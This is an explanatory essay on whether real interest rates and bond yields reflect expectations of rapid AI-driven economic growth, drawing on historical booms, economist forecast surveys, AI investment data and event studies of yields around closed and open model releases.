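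Britain had an active market in government bonds during the industrial revolution, but growth rose by only about one percentage point over several decades. Even if yields had risen one point for each extra point of growth, they would have gone up by only about one point, and the Napoleonic wars alone could easily have hidden such a slow change.

*AI, Productivity, and Rates* (Klein 2026) reports that output per hour in the United States grew by 3.6 percent a year during the productivity boom of about 1996 to 2004, up from 1.7 percent before. Real interest rates rose during the boom, from a starting point well above today's level.

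Rates moved in the direction the defenders expect, but the expected effect was small. If investors had known from the start that growth would be 1.9 points higher for eight years, the ten-year real yield would have risen by 0.3 points with a slope of 0.2, 0.8 with a slope of 0.5 and 1.5 with a slope of 1. Emerging-market debt crises in 1997 and 1998 were enough to push nominal yields down temporarily in the middle of the boom. TIPS did not exist before productivity accelerated, so there is no market measure of real yields from that time.

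### From 10 percent growth to 30 percent

East Asia's record narrows the gap between the evidence and the AI scenarios. Extrapolating from 10 percent growth to 30 percent means multiplying the observed rise in growth by 3.5 instead of 56. But the gap in living standards is still wide. Twenty years of 10 percent growth makes an economy 6.7 times larger, and 30 percent growth would do that in just over seven years. The Japanese and Korean records don't show how people would value money in the later years of a thirty-year boom.

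Those countries were also catching up with richer ones. Japanese families in the 1960s could look at American households and see the cars and refrigerators they would later buy, and planners could guess roughly where the boom would end. In an AI boom, there would be no richer country to copy, so it would be harder to foresee how long the boom would last and what goods it would produce.

The comparison fails most clearly on saving. At 10 percent growth, a country with capital worth three years of output has to save 30 percent of its output after depreciation, which is hard but possible. At 30 percent growth, it would have to save 90 percent. No change in habits could achieve that, so capital would have to become much scarcer relative to output. Even if people saved half of output, capital could be worth no more than 1.7 years of output. With capital's share of income at 36 percent, as in Maresca's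 2025 model, the return on capital before depreciation would be about 22 percent, compared with 12 percent when capital is worth three years of output. If AI took over work that people now do, capital's share would rise and the return would be higher still.

High saving could therefore have kept interest rates low in East Asia even if it could not do so at 30 percent growth. But that arithmetic applies to the return on capital. Government bond yields need not match that return, especially if governments hold interest rates down, as they mostly did in the fastest booms on record.

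## Do investors expect enormous growth, and how have yields responded to AI news?

How much growth investors expect depends on how likely they think 30 percent annual growth is. An investor who sees a 10 percent chance of it and a 90 percent chance of 2 percent growth expects 4.8 percent on average. Under the yield ceiling, however, that 10 percent chance can add at most 0.35 percentage points to a thirty-year yield.

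### What economists and AI experts forecast

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked several groups of people how fast the US economy will grow. According to the summary that the Forecasting Research Institute published under the same title, 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with excellent track records and 401 members of the public answered between October 2025 and February 2026. (Halperin and Trammell, who both appear elsewhere in this debate, are among the co-authors.)

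Respondents first forecast growth given everything they believed about AI and the economy, then forecast it again for three scenarios of what AI can do by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Automated researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average. They gave 47 percent to a moderate scenario, in which AI can complete almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days.

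The median forecast in every group, including employees of AI companies, was growth of 2.5 percent a year, compared with the 1.7 to 2 percent that governments and private forecasters typically expect. If the rapid scenario came true, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050, and the figure for experts in general was around 4 percent.

So the experts do not accept that very capable AI would lead to growth of 30 percent, a claim that defenders of the bond-market argument take from Davidson's work. An investor who shared the median economist's views and became certain of the rapid scenario would raise her growth forecast by one percentage point. With a slope of 0.5, that would add half a percentage point to yields. Yields could therefore be normal even if investors expect AI to outperform people, as long as they also expect the economy to grow at close to its usual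 pace.

The economists were cautious partly because earlier technologies such as electricity and the personal computer took decades to raise productivity. They also cited the years needed to build power plants and data centres, the ageing population, and the fact that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. Respondents with the highest forecasts mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these concerns.

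Medians can hide a small chance of something extreme, and bond prices depend on the whole range of outcomes. For the rapid scenario, the economists' 80 percent interval for growth in 2050 ran from 1 to 7 percent. At face value, that leaves about a one-in-ten chance of growth above 7 percent. Multiplying by the 14 percent chance of the scenario gives 1.4 percent, which could add no more than 0.05 points to a thirty-year yield. (Growth could also take off later, after slow progress up to 2030, so the true chance is somewhat higher.)

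Differences between the survey's capability scenarios account for only 5.2 percent of the variance in forecasts, according to a figure from the study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Most of the disagreement would remain even if everyone knew exactly what AI would be able to do in 2030, because people disagree about what such AI would do to the economy. Investors can therefore learn what AI is capable of from a new model without learning much about its economic effects.

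These answers are a limited guide to bond prices, because economists don't set yields and the survey closed in February 2026, so it doesn't reflect later AI developments. But better AI alone would not change the forecasts much if respondents kept their views about its economic effects. Even if economists were certain of the rapid scenario, their median forecast would rise only from 2.5 to 3.5 percent.

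### What AI investment implies

Companies that build data centres are betting on more growth than that. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) work out how much productivity would have to rise to justify the spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The five firms invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts put the total at $755 billion for 2026 and about $1.1 trillion for 2027.

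Let K be the value of the firms' AI capital before the boom, and m the factor by which AI makes that capital's sector more productive. If firms require the same return as before, they will want m times as much capital. In the first of four years, they replace the quarter of their equipment that wears out and buy another (m − 1)K. In each of the next three years, they replace a quarter of the larger stock. Their total spending is

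K(0.25 + m − 1 + 0.75m)

If the $155 billion of 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment, K was $620 billion. Spending from 2024 to 2027 adds up to about $2,450 billion, which gives m ≈ 2.7. Productivity in the AI sector has to rise almost threefold for the firms to break even.

The effect on the whole economy is much smaller, because the AI sector produced only about 3 percent of output before the boom. Without further breakthroughs, AI adds about 5 percent to GDP by 2030, or 0.8 percentage points a year. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 percent chance of another threefold jump in 2029 and again in 2030. One more jump would bring the total gain to 20 percent, and two would bring it to 58 percent, or about 8 percentage points a year. The average of the three outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is 26 percent.

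Only the first of these numbers comes from the investment data. The 50 percent chances are an assumption, chosen to represent the greatest possible uncertainty. The estimate of long-run growth, about 7 percent a year once AI dominates the economy, starts from the thirty-year real yield, adds an assumed 5 points for the risk of shares, and subtracts the dividend yield of about 1 percent to get the dividend growth that share prices imply. If the risk premium were 4 points instead of 5, the growth estimate would fall by a point. Because the yield is an input, the estimate isn't independent evidence on whether yields reflect growth.

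The firms may also be wrong. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble, or a race in which each company builds for a market that only one of them can win. Either way, the figure reflects what managers at a few companies believe, and most government bonds are bought by other people.

In one version of the model, each year brings a 4 percent chance of a boom that raises consumption by 93 percent. This possibility adds 3.7 points to average growth, more than doubling it, but raises the safe rate by only about half a point, which someone watching bond yields would probably miss. If the extra growth were certain, the safe rate would rise by the full 3.7 points, because the model has a slope of 1 for certain growth. The rise is smaller here because investors weigh the boom by what a dollar is worth to them when it happens. The model sets their aversion to risk at 3, so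 a dollar in the boom is worth 1/1.93³, or about 14 percent of its usual value, and 14 percent of 3.7 is roughly 0.5.

### Why Silicon Valley's expectations do not show in yields

The thirty-year real yield was 2.7 percent in May 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter, little changed from 2.75 percent on 31 March. The average daily changes that Christensen and Rudebusch report imply that the ten-year real yield rose by about 1.6 percentage points between January 2020 and September 2025. Yields are still far below the level we would expect if investors were confident of 30 percent growth and each percentage point of growth raised real yields by half a point.

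Halperin told the Mercatus Center that people in San Francisco are betting tens of billions of dollars and their careers on the belief that another industrial revolution is close. Asked whether the technology investors or the bond market would have to give way, he said perhaps neither, because AI companies could earn a great deal in a boom like that of the late 1990s without the economy ever growing by 30 percent. He thinks a much larger acceleration is possible in the long run, if AI comes close to automating all human work, but that markets are not pricing it in for the next five or ten years, and perhaps not for twenty.

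The investment figures support him on this point. The spending planned through 2027 pays for itself if AI adds 5 percent to GDP by 2030, and that much growth would barely raise a thirty-year yield. Investment of a trillion dollars a year in data centres is therefore compatible with a real yield of 2.7 percent. Low yields contradict only forecasts of much more growth than the spending requires.

Halperin also thinks the companies' borrowing is probably already pushing up interest rates. If so, investors expect less growth than one would infer from the yield alone.

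### Yields around the release of new models

So many things affect the level of yields that it is hard to infer modest changes in expected growth from it. Changes in yields when AI news arrives might be more informative. If AI progress makes investors expect faster growth, and faster growth raises interest rates, yields should rise when a lab releases a surprisingly good model.

Yields have tended to fall around major AI releases. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models, beginning with ChatGPT. They measured yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it, because outside testers often see models early and investors may need time to work out what a model means. Treasury yields fell by more than 10 basis points on average at some maturities and were still lower six weeks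 after the release. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too. Most of the movement began 10 to 15 days before the release.

To test whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with as many dates per year as there were real releases. They also corrected for testing many bonds at once. Random dates would produce results this extreme about 4 percent of the time with a window of 15 days on either side, and 13 percent of the time with the full 30-day window. The 30-day result does not meet the usual standard of 5 percent.

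Some releases impress people and others disappoint them, so Andrews and Farboodi also grouped the releases by whether Metaculus forecasts of when the first general AI system will appear moved earlier or later. The median date moved earlier at the time of 17 releases and later at the time of the other 13. The falls in yields are concentrated in the first group, where chance would produce such results less than 1 percent of the time in the shorter window and 4 percent of the time in the longer one. In the second group, yields did not change significantly at any maturity.

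A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other does not prove that the groups differ, especially when the second group has only 13 members. A better test is whether yields fell further when the forecasts moved further, and in the shorter window they did. The rank correlation between the change in the forecast date for general AI and the change in the ten-year inflation-linked yield is 0.61, so earlier dates went with lower yields. In the longer window the correlation is only 0.22, which could easily be due to chance.

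### What the falls would mean for expected growth

Andrews and Farboodi use a version of the Ramsey rule to infer changes in investors' beliefs from the falls in yields. The real rates that bond prices imply for years 10 to 20 dropped by about 0.098 points around the average release, compared with other dates. If real rates rise by 2 points for each extra point of expected consumption growth, this would mean that investors cut their forecast of annual growth by 0.049 points. The drop could instead mean that they lowered their estimate of the annual chance of either extinction or limitless abundance by 0.098 points, because any such chance adds directly to the interest rate.

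Andrews and Farboodi recognise that both readings look implausible once the effects of all the releases are added up. Over 30 releases, expected growth would have fallen by 1.5 points, which is most of rich countries' normal growth. A smaller slope implies an even larger fall. At 0.5, each release would have to lower expected growth by 0.2 points, for a total of 5.9 points, and investors would now expect the economy to shrink every year. If the slope is small, something other than growth expectations must have moved these yields.

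The other reading requires investors to have believed, before ChatGPT came out, that an extreme outcome had at least a 2.9 percent chance of happening each year, or almost 60 percent over thirty years. The thirty-year real yield was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, so without this fear or hope it would have been below −1 percent. Price movements are also evidence against the chance of extreme outcomes being the only cause of the yield changes. Such outcomes make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, but ordinary Treasury bonds gained value relative to inflation-linked ones around the releases, most clearly at long maturities. Investors seem to have lowered their forecasts of long-run inflation as well.

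(The totals assume that nothing happened between releases to reverse the effects. If investors regained their optimism in quieter weeks, the net change in their beliefs could be close to zero.)

What the studies observe is the left-hand side of an equation with several unknowns on the right:

change in yield = slope × change in expected growth + other effects of the news

Nobody measured how much investors' growth forecasts changed. The Metaculus question is about when AI will reach a certain level of ability, and the survey by Karger and colleagues suggests that people draw very different economic conclusions from the same abilities. So the falls in yields are not evidence of a negative relationship between expected growth and yields. They count against the claim that good news about AI must raise yields, because the total effect has been negative even if the effect through growth was positive.

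The other effects may include some from the models in which AI growth lowers safe rates, such as workers saving more because they fear for their jobs and government debt becoming safer as tax revenue grows. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of safer debt. The price of insurance against a US government default hardly moved around the releases, apart from a brief change early in the window. Corporate bond yields fell along with Treasury yields, which safer government debt would not obviously cause.

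Their model also suggests that greater uncertainty about growth played almost no role, which would weaken the explanation based on worried savers. But that test assumes the logarithm of growth follows a bell curve, and for a change as large as transformative AI, this assumption can predict even the wrong direction for the effect on yields. Worry about jobs therefore remains a reasonable explanation.

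None of the candidates explains why yields fell on good news but did not rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not really bad. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose on average by 1.3 points around releases in the group of 17 and by 0.5 points around those in the group of 13. But nearly all of that difference comes from 2022 and 2023, because forecasters were almost certain of the answer after that.

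Even if AI releases did lower yields, that would be weak evidence of how yields would respond to growth of 30 percent. Each release probably changed investors' views only slightly, and yields moved by about a tenth of a percentage point. Using those moves to predict what would happen if investors were certain of a boom would be as large an extrapolation as the one critics object to in the historical regressions.

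### Shorter windows and the rise in real rates since 2020

A window of 61 trading days contains a lot of news unrelated to AI. The windows also overlap. Together the 30 windows cover 1,830 days, but the period has only about 800 trading days, so a typical day falls in two windows. In 2025, when the labs released sixteen of the models, a typical day falls in about four. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate the overlapping effects, but this works fully only if every release affects yields in the same way.

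The noise is also large. If the thirty-year yield typically moves up or down by 6 basis points a day, chance alone would typically move it by 47 basis points over 61 days. The average change across 30 separate windows would still typically differ from zero by about 9 basis points. A fall of 10 basis points is barely larger than that, and overlapping windows would make the error larger because they contain less information than separate ones.

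Christensen and Rudebusch avoid much of this problem by looking only at the day of each release and the days just before and after. They study 26 release dates up to September 2025, taken from the same list with one date corrected. They also separate the term premium, the extra return investors want for committing money for a long time, from the real short-term rate investors expect five to ten years ahead. They estimate this expected rate with each of four bond-market models.

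All four estimates fell during the AI windows, by a total of 23 to 35 basis points, although one of the declines was not statistically significant. Over all days, the estimates rose by about a percentage point or more from their lows in 2020 and 2021, so AI releases do not account for the rise. Short windows miss any reaction that begins two weeks before a release, but they also show a fall, which makes it less likely that unrelated news produced the result in the longer windows.

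The ten-year real yield fell by about 97 basis points over the 75 trading days in the windows, much further than the long-run rate. The real yield covering the same five-to-ten-year period as the long-run rate fell by about 63 basis points, and the expected rate accounts for less than half of that fall. PIMCO, a large manager of bond funds, found a similar split using a model from Federal Reserve staff, attributing about half of the fall in long-term yields around AI releases to the term premium. In theory, expected growth affects the expected short-term rate. If half of the movement is in the term premium, a correct explanation of the falls may have little to do with growth.

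PIMCO also counted 43 days since January 2023 on which five labs released significant models. The real rate for years 5 to 10 fell by a total of about one percentage point on those days and rose by about two points on all other days, for a net rise of about one point. This result is not separate confirmation, because all these studies use many of the same releases and the same bond market over the same three years. An unrelated coincidence in that period would distort all their results.

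The cause of the rise in real rates is unclear. Christensen and Rudebusch find that news about government deficits accounts for about a fifth of the increase, and that the long-run rate fell around Federal Reserve meetings. Most of the rise came between 2021 and 2023, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022.

### Open and closed models

These studies mostly use the release dates of closed models, whose makers keep the internal workings secret. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) adds open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It covers 24 closed releases and 23 open ones, the latter from companies such as Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The table shows the change, in basis points, in thirty-year yields over 15 trading days on either side of a release.

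| | Closed models | Open models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Treasury bonds | −13 to −18 | +11 to +15 | 27 to 30 |
| Inflation-linked bonds | −7 to −10 | +7 to +9 | 15 to 18 |

The effect across all 47 releases together is close to zero. The best-supported results are the fall in yields around closed releases and the difference between closed and open releases. The rise around open releases is less certain, and in some tests it is hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields.

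This is hard to explain by what AI can do, because open and closed models use similar technology, and Björkegren finds that forecasts of general AI shift by similar amounts around both. He also finds no meaningful difference in yields between strong and weaker models, between releases near the frontier and those further behind, or between releases that brought the Metaculus date forward and those that pushed it back. The last finding conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's result, although they use only closed models. When they add 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, their pattern keeps its direction but becomes less significant.

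Investors may believe that closed and open AI models benefit different people. If the profits from closed models go to a few companies, worried workers may save more, which would lower yields. Open models could lead many ordinary firms to borrow and invest, which would raise yields. This explanation is plausible, but someone could have explained the opposite yield movements equally well.

The two kinds of release may have happened to fall at different moments in the bond market. These studies all assume that release dates are unrelated to anything else that moves yields. Andrews and Farboodi support that assumption with several checks. Their results for the 17 releases keep the same direction when they leave out any three dates, and long-term yields still fall significantly when they control for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. The falls at long maturities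 also stand out when they compare the releases with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports and Treasury auctions. These checks make coincidence less likely, but the data are still limited, as Björkegren himself stresses.

Release dates also capture only part of what investors learn about AI. Rumours, company earnings and experience at work may change their expectations gradually, on days that the event studies don't count as AI news. If investors became more optimistic about growth this way, yields could have risen because of AI between releases and still fallen around them. The event studies cannot rule this out, because they use all other days as the baseline for measuring a release's effect.
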